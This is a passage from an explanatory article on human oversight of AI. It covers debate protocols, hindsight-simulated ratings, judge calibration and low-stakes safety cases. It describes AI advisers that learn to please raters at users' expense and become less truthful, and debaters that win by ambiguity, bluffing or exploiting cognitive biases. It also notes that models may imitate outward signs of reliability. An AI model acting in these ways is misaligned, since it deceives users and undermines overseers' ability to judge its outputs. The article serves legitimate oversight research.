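With immediate ratings, the shopping adviser's satisfaction scores rose throughout training while the true benefit fell and eventually became negative. When the evaluator saw simulated consequences before rating, both rose and the benefit became positive. This worked even when the evaluator saw only some of the consequences, and seeing all of them aligned satisfaction with benefit. The pattern was similar for restaurants and courses. Liang and colleagues also found that shopping advisers trained on immediate ratings became worse on tests of truthfulness outside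 shopping, while those trained on the later ratings improved.

In an online study, real users were more satisfied and made better choices with the hindsight-trained models, which supported the main result. But AI evaluators supplied the ratings for training, so we don't know whether human raters would train equally good models.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because the AI has no incentive to distort a forecast that doesn't depend on what it says. This removes a reason to mislead the rater, but an independent forecast can still be wrong. If the simulator never predicts that a program will be hacked, a model gets no credit for warning about its security holes. The test tasks were also easy to simulate, because a television's resolution is a known fact that becomes obvious to its owner. A flaw in AI safety research might not become apparent for years,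 and a simulator would have to understand the research better than the judge does to predict it.

### Measuring judges claim by claim

Another approach is to find out which arguments mislead people and design the protocol to account for them. One untested proposal would have judges rate the truth of each claim in a debate, say how confident they are, and then choose a winner. Researchers could use the ratings to measure how well each judge distinguishes true claims from false ones and to identify which claims the judge got wrong, which they couldn't do from a single verdict.

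The ratings would also show how well a judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists express this as meta-d′, which is on the same scale as the ordinary sensitivity d′, and divide one by the other:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′.

A judge with a d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 0.6 has an M-ratio of 0.4. This judge can often tell truth from falsehood but has little sense of which of their own verdicts are unreliable.

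The proposal would also train one debater on data from psychology experiments, so that it learned to use biases such as framing. A third model would look for claims that exploit a bias, and either withhold them or show them with a warning. It isn't clear that this model could recognise manipulation in a long argument. Warnings may also do little to improve accuracy, since people who spotted the tactics in the detective debates were no more accurate than anyone else. The warnings would be useful only if they appeared more often on false claims than on true ones.

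AISI's research agenda treats systematic error as a problem of mechanism design, which means finding rules that get good results from imperfect participants. Several of the agenda's questions involve trade-offs that a developer could get badly wrong.

For example, one question in the agenda is whether training should give more weight to confident raters. Suppose two people choose the right answer with 60% confidence and a third chooses the wrong one with 90%. If we weight each vote by its log-odds, the two right votes have a combined weight of 0.81 and the wrong vote has 2.20, so the wrong answer wins. This weighting helps only if confidence goes with accuracy, as it did after the science debates but not after the detective ones.

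Giving people longer to think also reduces the number of ratings they can make. In a hundred hours, they can make 3,000 ratings at two minutes each, but only 300 at 20 minutes each. AISI notes that people should ideally decide quickly both when a choice is very easy and when it is so hard that more thought won't help. Researchers don't know whether people do this when they judge AI.

Another question is whether AI systems show outward signs of reliability, as experts sometimes do in their tone or the crispness of their answers. AISI suggests that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might provide such signs. A sign that raters can see directly would be risky to use in training, because models would learn to imitate it.

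The broader research programme is still young. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise. A related workshop paper, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), points out that psychologists have studied effects such as anchoring for decades, but researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text.

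### What has been tested with people?

Most of the remedies lack a direct test with human judges.

| Remedy | Evidence from people | Evidence from AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a debater overrule the judge | None known | None known |
| Modelling the rater's beliefs | None known | None known |
| Flagging claims that exploit biases | None known | None known |
| Juries | Voting helped, but debaters didn't adapt to the jury | Errors were strongly correlated |
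| Ratings after simulated consequences | Users did better with the trained models | Training improved the advice |
| Showing arguments for both answers | Less movement towards wrong answers | Fewer errors when the stronger model was wrong |
| Word limits for critics | None known | Prevented padding, but not bluffing |

AISI wants to test new protocols with people, who would also play the debaters where AI models aren't yet good enough. One candidate is cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano proposed because debaters could win by being ambiguous and changing their meaning later. It lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, which can't adjust its answer to suit the later argument. Researchers can reset an AI model to an earlier state but not a person, so a version with human debaters needs careful design. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* didn't use cross-examination,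 and AISI asks whether a new experiment with people could reproduce the benefits of cross-examination.

The agenda also calls for the first human tests of prover-estimator debate. The protocol's proofs require arguments that stay sound when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. AISI suggests making small changes to real debates to see whether people's verdicts change. If rewording a claim often reversed the verdict, the protocol would be unreliable with those judges even if the proof were correct.

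### Keeping the stakes low

A developer can also try to tolerate human error by using the AI only where mistakes do limited harm. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs covers an AI that does alignment research inside a company and isn't extremely superhuman. They think it is reasonable to treat this setting as low-stakes if security is good enough. A few mistakes would then be acceptable, and the developer could keep training the system while using it.

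The argument also needs exploration guarantees, meaning some assurance that the debaters don't avoid certain strategies during training. If Bob never tries a line of attack that would expose Alice, neither he nor the judge will learn that it works.

Debate can make the system honest only if honest debaters usually win. The safety case therefore depends on judges not making systematic errors that reward dishonesty. Irving says the safety case sketch identifies such errors as a weak point.

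Low stakes help much more with random errors than with systematic ones. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 research findings and the judges wrongly approve ten. If the ten mistakes are unrelated, later research will probably contradict some of them, and each does little damage in the meantime. If all ten overstate the safety of the next model, they will seem to confirm one another and could lead the company to deploy it. Further training wouldn't correct this if the same judges supplied the feedback. The company would need evidence that doesn't depend on the judges' opinion of an argument, such as an experiment in which anyone watching would notice if the model failed.
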